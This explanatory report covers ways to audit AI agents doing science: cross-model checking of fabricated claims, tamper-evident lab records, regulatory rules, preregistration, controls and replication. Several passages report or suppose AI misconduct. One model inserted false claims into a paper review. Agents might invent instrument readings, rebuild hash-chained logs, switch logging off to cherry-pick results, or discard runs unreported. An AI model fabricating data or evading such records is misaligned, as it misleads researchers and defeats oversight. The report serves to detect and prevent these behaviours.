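The comparison between Claude Code and Codex supports using different models as auditors. Assuming both divided the papers into similar claims, Codex found at least 128 confirmed fabrications that Claude Code had missed. It also raised 67 false alarms, including 54 where the human reviewers thought there was too little evidence to decide. It would be sensible to accept the findings both auditors agree on and send the disagreements to a person. Both auditors will still miss some fabrications, since models from different companies learn from much of the same text.

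*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a September 2026 incident involving Anthropic's Fable 5, which was both the subject of the study and an assistant in reviewing the paper. The model produced accurate tables from the result files alongside three false or unsupported claims about the paper's design. The author noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. The model then wrote: "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how such a problem can be hard to notice during ordinary work, since spot-checking the tables would have made the rest of the answer seem more trustworthy than it was.

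The model's admission was also poor evidence, since a model may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. The source documents settled the matter. For the same reason, these audits are strongest where they depend least on the model's opinion, such as when running code, comparing a number with a log or looking up a reference. There is less reason to use an independent model for these checks, because a database lookup gives the same answer whichever model requests it.

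A model that is better at conversation is not necessarily a better auditor. *TAB-AUDIT* found that models with extensive training to follow instructions could smooth over inconsistencies in a table, and that older models without this training sometimes detected more.

### Which checks work on a physical experiment

Suppose the agent in the magnesium experiment described at the beginning reports that 8 millimolar magnesium gave 0.50 grams of protein per litre, as the mean of four replicates. An auditor could follow the same stages as FabScore. The claim contains a concentration, a yield and a number of replicates. The design file shows which wells should have held 8 millimolar magnesium, and the plate reader's file shows how many of those wells the reader measured. If there are only two readings, the auditor can show that the claim of four replicates is false without running a new experiment.

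The auditor can also repeat the calculation from the saved readings. The same signal and standard curve always give 0.50 grams per litre, so if the report had listed 0.55, the auditor would see the error.

An auditor can't run the same plate again, because the protein mixture has been used up. A second plate is a new experiment, with new dispensing errors and perhaps a new batch of cell extract. A program can be rerun repeatedly with the same data and random numbers, and should return almost exactly the same result each time.

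Random variation makes repeating an experiment a much less sensitive test of honesty than recalculating the result from the saved readings. If each four-well mean has the 8.5% standard error of Ginkgo's plates, the difference between the original and a repeat has a standard error of about 12%, so the two must differ by roughly 24% before chance is an unlikely explanation. An agent that inflated a yield by 15% would usually go undetected after one honest repetition, whereas recalculation would reveal a change of 1%.

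| Check | Computational experiment | Physical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the references | Works | Works equally well |
| Recalculate results from raw data | Works | Works if the laboratory kept the raw instrument files |
| Compare the described method with what was done | The code shows the procedure | The command log shows what the machines were told to do |
| Run the experiment again | Gives nearly the same number | Needs new material and gives a different number |
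| Look for runs the report left out | Trace logs list them | Instrument logs and stock records can list them |

Comparing the reported method with the procedure is the check that weakens most when applied to laboratory experiments. Code that trains a model is the procedure itself, but a command to a dispenser is only an instruction, which the dispenser may not have carried out correctly.

Some evidence from physical work outlasts the experiment. If a measurement leaves the sample intact, as an X-ray scan of a powder usually does, the laboratory can keep the sample for someone else to measure again. A published file can also contradict the paper's claim, as A-Lab's structure file for Mg3NiO4 did. A routine comparison of claims with files, like the one between methods and code, could have caught that contradiction before publication.

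In a laboratory, the shortcuts that agents take under pressure could include shortening an incubation or running fewer replicates than planned. A contract written beforehand also helps detect these shortcuts, as long as the auditor compares it with the instrument logs and not with the agent's own account.

An agent that can write to the data folder could do the equivalent of hard-coding a success rate by creating a file of plausible fluorescence readings, with realistic scatter, for a plate that nobody filled. An auditor who recalculated the yield from that file would get the reported value. To catch the fabrication, the auditor needs either a copy of the instrument's readings that did not pass through the agent or a new sample measured by someone else.

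## Keeping experimental records that the agent cannot alter

The remedy for invented readings is to have instruments send raw data directly to storage that the agent can read but not change. The agent keeps its interpretation elsewhere, with a link to the data it used. To revise that interpretation, it writes a new one, and the readings stay as they were.

### One reading, from the plate reader to the paper

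Suppose a well with 8 millimolar magnesium gives a signal of 12,000 units. The plate reader's computer saves the measurement in a file. A small program called the collector runs under an account the agent can't use. It copies the file to protected storage, gives it a record number and adds the details a later reader will need. The agent opens a read-only copy, converts 12,000 units to 0.50 grams per litre, and saves that value in its notebook with the record number. If a paper reports a mean of four replicates, an auditor can use their record numbers to find the original measurements.

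| Detail to capture | Example | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Sample identity | Plate barcode, well position, stock bottle numbers | Two swapped plates |
| Instrument | Serial number | An offset between two machines of the same model |
| Calibration state | The standard curve in use and the date of the last check | Readings converted with an outdated curve |
| Time | Start and end of the incubation | A 30-hour incubation reported as 20 hours |
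| Protocol version | The exact design file that the machines ran | A recipe that changed between rounds |
| Software version | Instrument software, analysis code and language model | A yield that changed only because the analysis did |
| Failed runs | Discarded plates, error messages and retries | A report that includes only the runs that worked |

Failed runs can easily go missing from the record. noze's *Model Hardware Standard* describes a physical test at Carnegie Mellon University in which an agent measured how a response changed with dose. The first plate went up to 200 micrograms per millilitre, and the signal saturated. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result without asking anyone. The decision was sensible, but a reader who sees only the second curve can't tell whether the agent was correcting a saturated signal or repeating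 the experiment until it got a favourable result.

Records also need to include retries within a run. When bubbles caused an error at Genentech, Claude first retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. A log of only successful transfers would not show that this well had been handled differently from the others.

Records are most vulnerable between the sensor and the collector. The plate reader at Carnegie Mellon had no programming interface, only on-screen menus. An agent that can use such menus may also be able to overwrite a saved file before the collector copies it. The agent's accounts on both the instrument's computer and the storage system therefore need restrictions.

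### How a hash chain exposes an edit

File permissions can stop an agent from altering records, but they don't stop an administrator, and they don't help an outsider who receives a copy of the data check whether it has been changed. Cryptographic hashes can reveal such changes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, and changing a single digit in the file changes about half of those bits.

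In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on both the entry and the fingerprint before it. A toy version shows how this works. Start with 1. For each new reading, multiply the previous fingerprint by 37, add the reading and keep the last three digits. Four replicate wells with yields in milligrams per litre give this log:

| Entry | Yield | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
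| 1 | 510 | 37 × 1 + 510 = 547 | 547 |
| 2 | 490 | 37 × 547 + 490 = 20,729 | 729 |
| 3 | 310 | 37 × 729 + 310 = 27,283 | 283 |
| 4 | 500 | 37 × 283 + 500 = 10,971 | 971 |

The mean of the readings is about 453. If an agent deletes the low third reading, 310, the mean rises to 500, but the last reading now comes directly after the second, so its fingerprint becomes 473 instead of 971. If the agent instead changes 310 to 490, the last two fingerprints become 463 and 631. In both cases, anyone who knows that the log should end in 971 can see that it has changed.

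The toy function is too weak for real use because, after changing 310 to 490, the agent could restore the final 971 by changing the last reading to 840. Nobody has published a practical way to find such a compensating change for SHA-256.

Even a strong chain doesn't protect the record if the agent controls all of it, because the agent could change one reading and recalculate every later fingerprint so that the chain is still valid. The laboratory therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to somewhere the agent can't alter it, such as a partner laboratory or a public log. This outside copy also exposes the deletion of entries from the end of the log. If someone deleted the last two of four entries, the first two would still form a valid chain, so their fingerprints alone wouldn't reveal the deletion.

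An append-only log lets users add entries but not change existing ones. If a technician finds that a well was mislabeled, they add the correction as a new entry, and the original stays visible.

### Signatures and timestamps

The collector digitally signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file hasn't changed since. The signature is good evidence of where the file came from only if the agent can't use the key or feed files to the collector. For example, if the collector signs everything in a folder that the agent can write to, invented readings placed there will get a valid signature.

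An outside service creates a trusted timestamp by adding the time to the file's hash and signing both. It never receives the data itself. The timestamp proves that the file existed at that time, but not when the measurement took place. A file stamped at midnight could hold real readings from the afternoon or numbers invented at 11:59. Even stamping each file within a minute doesn't rule out invented data, because a program can invent a plate of readings in seconds. The main benefit is that the agent can't adjust the data a week later, when it knows which result it needs.

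Similar methods can document the software. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would host TRACE, an open specification for hardware-backed evidence of what AI agents ran. AMD, Intel and Microsoft helped develop it. Such evidence could show which analysis program processed a plate's data, but not what was in the wells.

### What an intact record cannot prove

A signed reading can still come from a rotated plate or a miscalibrated instrument, and its signature will be just as valid.

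An agent could test ten recipes with the log collector switched off, then switch it on and rerun only the best one. The resulting record would be genuine but very misleading, because it would omit the ten earlier tests.

Evidence from outside the log can reveal some of these gaps. If the plate reader numbers its own runs and the log jumps from 1,042 to 1,044, someone should ask about run 1,043. Similarly, a laboratory that bought 480 plates, has 12 left and logged the use of 460 needs to account for the other eight. Computational work uses no plates, so an agent can analyse the same data a hundred times without leaving such evidence. The only protection for this work is to store the agent's trace log where the agent can't edit it.

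### What medicine makers already have to record

Drug regulators have dealt with altered and missing records for decades, and people were responsible for most of them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its expectations for manufacturers in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). FDAnews' *FDA Releases Data Integrity Guidance in Q&A Format* lists the five principles, known as ALCOA. Data should be "attributable, legible, contemporaneously recorded, an original or true copy, and accurate".

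Protected storage helps most with keeping originals and recording them on time, but it can't make a reading accurate. Attribution becomes harder with agents, because if an agent works through a scientist's login, its actions are logged under the scientist's name. The agent needs its own account, and the record needs to include the model version.

The binding US rules on electronic records are in Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* sets out the main requirements:

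- Only authorised people may use the system, and it must check that they have authority for each kind of action.
- A secure audit trail, generated by the computer, must record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record.
- "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information."
- The laboratory must validate the system, including its ability to detect invalid or altered records.
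- Where appropriate, the system must check that data or instructions come from a valid source.
- The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record itself.

The section also requires written policies that hold people responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures, so a scientist who signs an agent's report takes responsibility for it. It does not mention AI agents or require hash chains.

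Part 11 applies to electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as those for manufacturing medicines. The FDA's rules for laboratory safety studies do not cover basic exploratory work. Neither set of rules therefore requires a university laboratory searching for battery materials to keep an audit trail, although its funder or a journal may ask for one.

#### The European rules in late 2026

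The European Union has similar rules for manufacturers in its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). Annex 11 of the guide covers computerised systems. The 2011 version applies until a revision takes effect, according to the software vendor Scilife. In 2025, the European Commission asked for comments on a revised Annex 11, a revised chapter on documentation and a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence in its *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

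The draft *Annex 22*, which European regulators wrote with PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, would keep language models out of "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses, the draft allows only models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. If a company uses a language model for non-critical work, qualified staff must be responsible for checking that its output is suitable.

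The draft also requires that when a company splits its data into training and test sets, the model's developers never have access to the test set. The company has to protect that set with access controls and an audit trail, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how many times it used the data. Without such controls, developers could tune a model to the test set, and a high score would be little evidence that the model works on new data.

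The proposed ban on language models may be dropped. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received about 1,300 comments on Annex 22, according to EMA (2026) meeting notes. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs its inspectors' working group, told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafters would have to decide whether to judge models by their impact rather than by whether their output is predictable. EMA was still considering the question when it held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July.

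EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending the final texts of Annexes 11 and 22 to the European Commission. In April, GMP Publishing reported that about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 had yet to be reviewed in detail. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, when Pharmaceutical Online published *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* by the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari.

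Bhandari also describes a case that shows why complete records are useful even when a person approves every result. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and its quality team approved each rating. Each rating looked reasonable on its own, and the pattern could only be seen across many records. When Bhandari's team compared several months of ratings by site, they noticed that one site never got a high rating. The tool had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, while this site packaged products, so it looked for words such as "sterile" and scored problems low when it didn't find them. Some of those problems should have had a high rating.

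Both annexes cover the manufacture of medicines and their active ingredients, not research. Even if the final Annex 22 bans language models from critical uses, an agent could still choose experiments in a discovery laboratory. The rules would apply later, if the company used the agent to decide whether a batch was safe to sell.

### Standards for laboratory data

A record is more useful if software from another company can read it. Four existing standards address different parts of this problem. SiLA 2 is a common language for controlling laboratory instruments. According to noze, it dates from 2018 and is actively maintained. AnIML is a file format for analytical measurements. The Allotrope Foundation, set up by pharmaceutical companies, publishes data formats and a shared vocabulary. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), is a general way to describe where data came from.

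| Standard | What it contributes | What it leaves to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| SiLA 2 | Uniform commands and responses that software can log | Storing and protecting the log |
| AnIML | Samples, steps, results, audit entries and signatures in one file | Making sure the entries are true |
| Allotrope | The same names for the same quantities across manufacturers | Deciding who may write the data |
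| W3C PROV | Links between a value, its sources and whoever produced it | Checking that the links are real |

PROV describes origins with three kinds of object: entities such as a data file, activities such as a calculation, and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. For the magnesium result, it would link the yield of 0.50 grams per litre to the calculation that generated it, and link that calculation to the plate reader file and standard curve it used and to the AI agent that ran it. But an AI agent could write a valid PROV file that names a plate reader file the agent never opened. A link is better evidence if the storage system writes it when the agent opens the file.

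#### The Model Hardware Standard

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) is a newer standard for agents that operate equipment directly. Anthropic developed it initially with the Janelia Research Campus and opened it to selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026. Each device gets a driver that translates simple commands, such as "read temperature" or "set temperature". Users describe the device in ordinary language, alone or in conversation with an agent. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce.

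The announcement doesn't mention provenance or audit logs. The text of the standard was not public when noze checked on 29 August, and there was no written security model. It is therefore unclear whether an MHS driver keeps any record that the agent can't change.

The instrument driver would be a natural place to keep an independent log, since commands and readings pass through it. But if an agent helps write the driver, the readings pass through software that the agent influenced. A person should review and lock the driver before anyone treats its log as independent.

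The early physical tests are more informative about safety than about records. The Carnegie Mellon team created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and a disconnected camera, and the system blocked all six before any device moved. At the quantum-computing company QuEra, Claude wrote a script that returns a laser to its exact frequency, and the script succeeded in 695 of 700 tests with no agent involved. A fixed script like this is much easier to document than an agent that decides each step as it goes, because a laboratory can store the script's hash as the protocol version.

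Anthropic has also released a research application that it says produces "auditable artifacts" (*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026). If an agent can edit these files afterwards, they need fingerprints stored where the agent cannot change them, like any other record.

### Registering a plan before the data arrive

Protecting the raw data doesn't stop an agent from choosing which analysis to report after seeing the results. Suppose a recipe has no effect, and the agent tries ten independent analyses that each have a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one shows an effect is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the agent reports only that analysis, its conclusion will be wrong even though the raw data are genuine and the calculation is correct.

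In advance registration, the agent files a plan before the machines fill the plate. The plan might state that 8 millimolar magnesium will yield more than 6 millimolar, that each dose gets four wells, and that the agent will exclude a well only if the dispenser reports an error. The log records the plan before the readings. The agent may still run other analyses, but a reader can see that they came later.

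A self-driving laboratory can't register a whole campaign this way, because each round depends on the last, but it can register a prediction for each round before the plate reader starts. If the agent may file as many plans as it likes, it could file 20 and cite only the one that worked, so the registry has to show all the plans, including abandoned ones.

#### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes a belief-tracking protocol, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, that includes a registry of this kind. Its developers tested the protocol in computational work. The registry is an append-only, hash-chained log, and each hypothesis comes with a prediction that the agent can test. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only if its probability is at least 0.8 and refuted only if it is at most 0.2, and it must give a reason for shelving one.

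The tasks were to find out which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable in three families of compounds, and why. In one task, the agent gave a plausible electronic explanation a probability of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after testing. A refined version began at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The log records both failures, which a finished paper might well leave out.

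Over three runs, the ordinary planning agent in the comparison spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Only the other agent had a tool for recording beliefs, so the difference mainly shows that it used the tool. The comparison did not measure whether the protocol led to more correct conclusions. In all three tasks, the agent checked its final rule by predicting structures for compounds it had not examined, which is better evidence than a fit to old results.

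The agent also decided whether its own evidence was good enough to count. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 was eventually supported. The paper acknowledges that this could mean either that the initial judgements were good or that the tests were too easy to pass. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at an average of 0.81, so a typical merged hypothesis met the threshold for support before it had been tested itself.

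The registry also depends on what the agent submits. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any hypothesis. In a physical laboratory, the collector could automatically attach each reading to the registered prediction, so the agent could not leave out unwelcome readings.

The hash-chained log sits in the run's own directory, and the agent can write and run code. If that code can also write to the directory, the agent could in principle rebuild the whole chain, which is the weakness described above. Sending the latest fingerprint elsewhere would make the rebuild detectable. As a separate improvement, the paper suggests having an independent auditor review the evidence and changes in belief.

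### What complete records cost

Numerical readings take little storage. The 480 plates in the GPT-5 protein study have 184,320 wells, so one eight-byte reading per well takes about 1.5 megabytes. A 32-byte hash for every plate adds about 15 kilobytes.

Images take far more space. Suppose a camera takes four one-megabyte pictures of every transfer, and each well needs ten transfers. One 384-well plate then produces about 15 gigabytes, and 480 plates produce 7.4 terabytes. That still fits on one large hard drive, but video from several cameras would not. A laboratory can reasonably delete routine pictures after a few months, as long as it sets the rule in advance and the agent doesn't choose which ones to delete.

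A company can publish a hash without publishing the data, but short entries need extra protection. A yield between 0 and 10 grams per litre, rounded to two decimal places, has only about a thousand possible values, so a competitor could hash them all and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number to the entry before hashing prevents this. Personal data should stay out of a log that nobody can edit, because the law may require the laboratory to delete it. The laboratory can store patient details separately and put only a hash, protected in the same way, in the log.

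Labour is probably the largest cost, because someone has to label stock bottles, keep the clocks in agreement, test the collector after software updates and investigate missing run numbers. Hand-mixed reagents are especially awkward because no instrument records them. A small academic laboratory could start with the plate reader's raw files, the design files and a daily fingerprint sent to a colleague elsewhere, which would take little work after setup. Photographing every transfer makes more sense for the few results the laboratory intends to publish.

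## Confirming results with controls, second methods and second laboratories

A protected record can prove that a plate reader returned 12,000 units for a well, but checking whether that number was right usually takes another measurement. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the faults to look for in biology.

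A second measurement catches only errors that it doesn't share with the first. These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

| Check | Errors it can expose | Errors it shares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative controls | Dead reagents, background signal, binding to the wrong thing | Mistakes in the candidates' own wells |
| Coded control samples | Invented readings, wishful interpretation, mixed-up wells | Problems that affect only the real samples |
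| Retest on fresh samples | Lucky noise, a contaminated well, a one-off dispensing error | Bad stocks, a flawed procedure, a misleading assay |
| A different physical principle | Artefacts of the first assay or instrument | A contaminated or mislabelled sample, if both methods use it |
| Another laboratory | Local equipment, reagents and habits | Anything the laboratories have in common, such as the protocol |

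### How much a second test adds

Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 candidates, of which 1% work. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, its assay flags 90 of the 100 that work and 495 of the 9,900 that don't.

| | Truly work | Don't work | Share that truly work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Positive on one test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Positive on two independent tests | 81 | 25 | 77% |

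Each independent positive result multiplies the odds that a candidate works by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The laboratory runs the second test only on the 585 positives, which adds about 6% to the number of measurements. The second test also wrongly rejects nine more candidates that work.

The 77% depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. If all 495 false positives come from contamination in the samples, and the second test uses the same samples, all 495 pass again. Only 81 of the 576 positives are then real, or 14%, slightly lower than after one test. Even if contamination explains only a fifth of the false positives, 99 of them pass the second test along with about 20 others, and the share of positives that are real falls to 41%.

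### Controls and the myoglobin screen

A positive control should give a signal and a negative control should not. If the positive control fails, a negative result for a candidate means little, because the assay might have missed a candidate that works. Choosing a negative control is harder, because it has to resemble the candidates in any way that could cause a false signal.

On 16 October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presented VERID, the control system for laboratory robots, and a related project, a physical search for aptamers, which are short strands of DNA that fold into shapes that bind a protein. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes the search.

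Agents designed about 1,000 DNA sequences in each of three rounds. The targets were thrombin, which helps blood clot, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. The laboratory fixed the target protein to magnetic beads, mixed in the DNA, pulled out the beads with a magnet and sequenced the DNA attached to them. A sequence counts as enriched if it is more common on the beads than in the starting mixture.

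In the second round for myoglobin, the share of sequences enriched at least twofold rose from 6.5% to 12.4%. The laboratory had also run a control using beads with no protein on them. But after the analysis corrected for DNA that stuck to these bare beads, the hit rate among new designs had fallen from 10.2% to 3.7%.

Testing sequences against proteins they were not designed for gave even clearer evidence. Myoglobin bound 72 of 517 sequences designed for other proteins (13.9%), but only 17 of 183 designed for myoglobin (9.3%). Nearly all the cross-reacting sequences were G-quadruplexes, compact folds that form in DNA rich in the base guanine. The agent that analysed the data concluded that these sequences stick to many surfaces because they are negatively charged.

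Cutts and colleagues summarise this as a fall in specificity to 19.1% (17 of the 89 binders). That percentage depends on the mix of sequences in the pool, so the two binding rates are easier to interpret. If myoglobin had bound every kind of sequence equally often, the percentage would have been 26% (183 of 700).

The pool also included random DNA sequences as a more generic control, but these did not reveal the problem. None scored as a hit in any round, presumably because random DNA rarely folds into a G-quadruplex. The positive controls for myoglobin were four published aptamers, and none of them bound. The agents suggested several reasons, including the salts in the buffer and the extra DNA attached to each end of the sequences. Until someone finds the reason, some of the designs that appeared not to bind may be real binders.

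For the third round, the agents moved 72.3% of the new myoglobin designs to other shapes, and the corrected hit rate rose to 33.5%. Without the bare beads, the search would probably have moved in the opposite direction. A program trained on uncorrected data from the early rounds learned to favour guanine-rich sequences, and its predictions for later rounds were worse than chance.

Using a control also requires choosing how to analyze the data. The agent found that the correction it had used for myoglobin would have increased false positives for thrombin, so it proposed another rule. This was sensible, but such a rule is safer if the laboratory registers it before the data arrive.

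张 (2026) writes in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on the announcement, that Google considers the system a research prototype, with scientists reviewing sequences, checking plans and supervising the robots.

### Coded control samples

An agent that knows which wells are controls can treat them differently. With coded samples, a person or a separate program places known samples among the unknown ones under ordinary sample numbers, and keeps the key where the agent can't read it. The laboratory opens the key only after the agent has filed its report.

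If an agent invents the values for a fraction *f* of the wells, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly placed controls is among them is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If an agent invents 10% of the values, ten coded controls give a 65% chance of catching it, and 29 give a 95% chance. Twenty-nine controls take up less than 8% of a 384-well plate. The calculation assumes that an invented value would be clearly wrong for the control, and that the agent can't recognise controls from their position or from suspiciously round concentrations.

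VERID's developers used coded samples in one of their tests. VERID tracks the contents of each well, the position and shape of every plate, lid and pipette tip on the robot's deck, and the height of any liquid. It keeps this information between programs, so when communication failed during a dilution of the fourth dye, the robot could resume from that point. Its simulation also detected a plan to lower eight tips that span 72.0 millimetres into a trough 71.2 millimetres long.

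*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* describes a blind test in which an automated program prepared four mixtures, each containing two dyes. A separate agent had to work out the contents from overhead camera images. Plate reader measurements of sealed portions of the same mixtures were used to score the agent's answers, and the agent never saw the scores.

One agent's error rose from 247 to 307 over four cycles of experiments, where zero is perfect. It worked out from its own data that concentrated dye was saturating the camera and that very small transfers were unreliable. But only a check against the sealed portions showed that its answers had become worse as it collected more data. Its successor received notes on technique but no information about the samples, and finished with an error of 58 on new mixtures. Both results come from single runs, and some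 dye pairs are much harder to separate than others, so the notes may explain only part of the improvement.

### Repeating the experiment on fresh samples

Retesting with fresh samples protects against overestimated top results and accidents in a single well, but not against a fault in the procedure itself. VERID's tests with dyed water included two such faults.

In one test, the robot was supposed to dilute dyes twofold at every step, but it diluted most of them only about 1.4- to 1.5-fold. The tips were drawing liquid from the bottom of the well, where the denser dye had settled, so they carried forward almost 70% of the dye instead of half. At 1.45-fold per step, ten steps dilute a sample 41-fold instead of 1,024-fold, which leaves it 25 times too concentrated. Repeating the dilution would not have corrected the error. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing from bottom to top brought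 the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

The other fault involved a robot with eight pipetting channels. The eighth channel's readings were 28% to 47% lower than expected for every dye, so the channel looked broken. But the agent had mixed the dye with only the first seven channels, because eight tips didn't fit in the trough. It ran the test again with dry tips, and all eight channels delivered the same amount. It then mixed with channels 2 to 8, and channel 1 had the low reading.

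The seven mixing tips had each kept a film of concentrated dye, which added about 41% to the transfer. The eighth channel was correct, so a laboratory that averaged the channels or discarded the eighth would have been left with a wrong result.

A repeat is more informative if it also changes the channels and the batch of stock, because it can then show whether the result comes from the recipe or the equipment.

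### Measuring by a different physical principle

Analyzing a data file a second time does not repeat the measurement. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files for a chemical sample and calculated a purity of 96.4%, where the laboratory had found 96.33%. The agreement is good evidence that Claude read the files correctly. But if the laboratory had put the wrong vial in the instrument, both figures would describe the wrong compound.

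The same test included a check that needed another measurement. Claude suspected that four peaks in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum came from hydrogen atoms attached to nitrogen or oxygen. Adding heavy water replaces such atoms with deuterium, so their peaks should shrink or disappear. The laboratory had already run this experiment. Claude first read the data as showing that all four peaks had disappeared, but when it checked its work it found that only two had.

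Cutts and colleagues tested eight of their thrombin aptamers with a second method. They made each one separately with a fluorescent label and measured how the brightness of the beads changed with the amount of DNA. This avoids errors from copying and sequencing a mixed pool. Six of the eight showed binding that increased with concentration, and the correlation with the pooled results was 0.90. With only eight points, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

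The thrombin was still attached to magnetic beads, so DNA that binds only because of how the protein sits on the bead would give a false positive in both methods. A method with both molecules free in solution would be more independent. The paper reports the labelled test only for thrombin, the easier target, so the improved myoglobin results in the third round rest on the pooled screen alone. The same kind of evidence had been misleading a round earlier, although this time the controls were in place from the start.

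### Four laboratories and one catalyst

Replication in another laboratory is the most demanding check, and it can be hard even when everyone cooperates, as a recent example shows. Groups at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, Stanford, Pennsylvania State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara tested the same rhodium-based catalyst, which turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, to get data for training AI models that predict how catalysts perform. They agreed on the protocols beforehand and published the results in *Nature Catalysis* in July 2026.

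The four groups still measured different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. SLAC's account of the study, *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key* (Zandonella, 2026), gives no figures for the spread. The teams reviewed their methods and found a handful of causes. One of the largest was how hard each laboratory shook or stirred the mixture.

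After the groups standardised their work further, the results "began to look more consistent". They recommend more uniform reactor designs, operating protocols and experimental conditions.

A model trained on the original data might have learned differences between the laboratories. If one group had tested mostly catalyst A and another mostly catalyst B, a difference in stirring would have looked like a difference between the catalysts. A single automated laboratory avoids this problem because it stirs every sample the same way, but its results may not hold in other laboratories, and its own data would not show that.

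Standardisation also limits what agreement between the laboratories can show. Once all four stir at the same speed, their results no longer show what happens at other speeds. They also used the same catalyst, so they could all be measuring the effect of an impurity in it. If they shared a mislabelled calibration gas, all their results would shift in the same direction.

The groups had also compared results before they changed their methods, so they reached their later agreement partly by working towards it. A stricter test would be to give the written protocol to a fifth laboratory that had not taken part in the discussions. If that laboratory gets the same result, the protocol contains everything needed to reproduce it. To test the scientific claim rather than the protocol, another group should make its own catalyst and choose its own reactor.

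### Claude's protein binders at two contract laboratories

A designer that doesn't produce the data has fewer ways to fabricate it. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes Anthropic's 2026 trial of this arrangement. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview computationally designed binders, small proteins meant to stick to a particular target protein, and two outside companies made and tested them.

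Claude delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Anthropic shuffled the sequences and ordered them without saying which model had designed them or how it had ranked them. Neither company saw the other's data.

| | Adaptyv Bio, Lausanne | Twist Bioscience, South San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| How it made the design | In a cell-free mixture | In human cells, attached to part of an antibody |
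| What it fixed to the sensor | The design | The design, through the antibody part |
| Concentrations of target | Five | Six |
| Unrelated protein as a control | No | On five plates |

Both companies mainly used surface plasmon resonance, which detects protein sticking to a thin metal film by its effect on reflected light. The second laboratory therefore provided an independent check on production and handling, but a much less independent one on the physical principle behind the measurements.

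#### Where the two laboratories agreed and disagreed

Of the 1,235 designs that both companies measured, they agreed on 1,099, or 89%. Most designs don't bind, so even two laboratories guessing at random would often agree. Shanehsazzadeh reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

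This implies that chance would produce about 62% agreement. The companies agreed far more often, but the 136 disagreements are too many to ignore.

Twist and Adaptyv disagreed about one design against a Nipah virus protein. Twist's data passed the quality checks and suggested weak binding, but Adaptyv saw no response. Twist's signal rose and fell in sharp rectangular steps, and the same steps appeared with the unrelated control protein, a sign that the sensor was responding to a change in the liquid and not to binding.

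Another target, the mature form of the protein GDF-8, clumped together and stuck to the sensors at both laboratories, so Anthropic excluded all 120 designs against it. This fault was obvious, but a target that was only slightly sticky could have given false positives that both laboratories confirmed.

Controls help to interpret failures. None of Claude's 90 designs against maltose-binding protein bound to it, but a known binder did on Adaptyv's plates, so the assay could detect binding. The result for the latent form of GDF-8 is weaker evidence because its plate had no controls.

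#### What the 27% hit rate means

In the final count, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) were binders, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one. A high hit rate also makes each positive result more believable. With the error rates from the earlier example, a positive result is right about 87% of the time if 27% of designs truly bind, but 15% of the time if 1% do.

Binding rates differed widely between targets. On an artificial protein called BBF-14, only three of 90 designs bound, all weakly. The 90 failures against maltose-binding protein suggest that the final labels have a false-positive rate below about 3%, if the rate is similar across targets. But a 3% rate would produce about three false binders in 90, so all three BBF-14 results could be false. None of the three designs responded to the unrelated control protein, which counts in their favour, but they need another test more than most of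 the other binders do.

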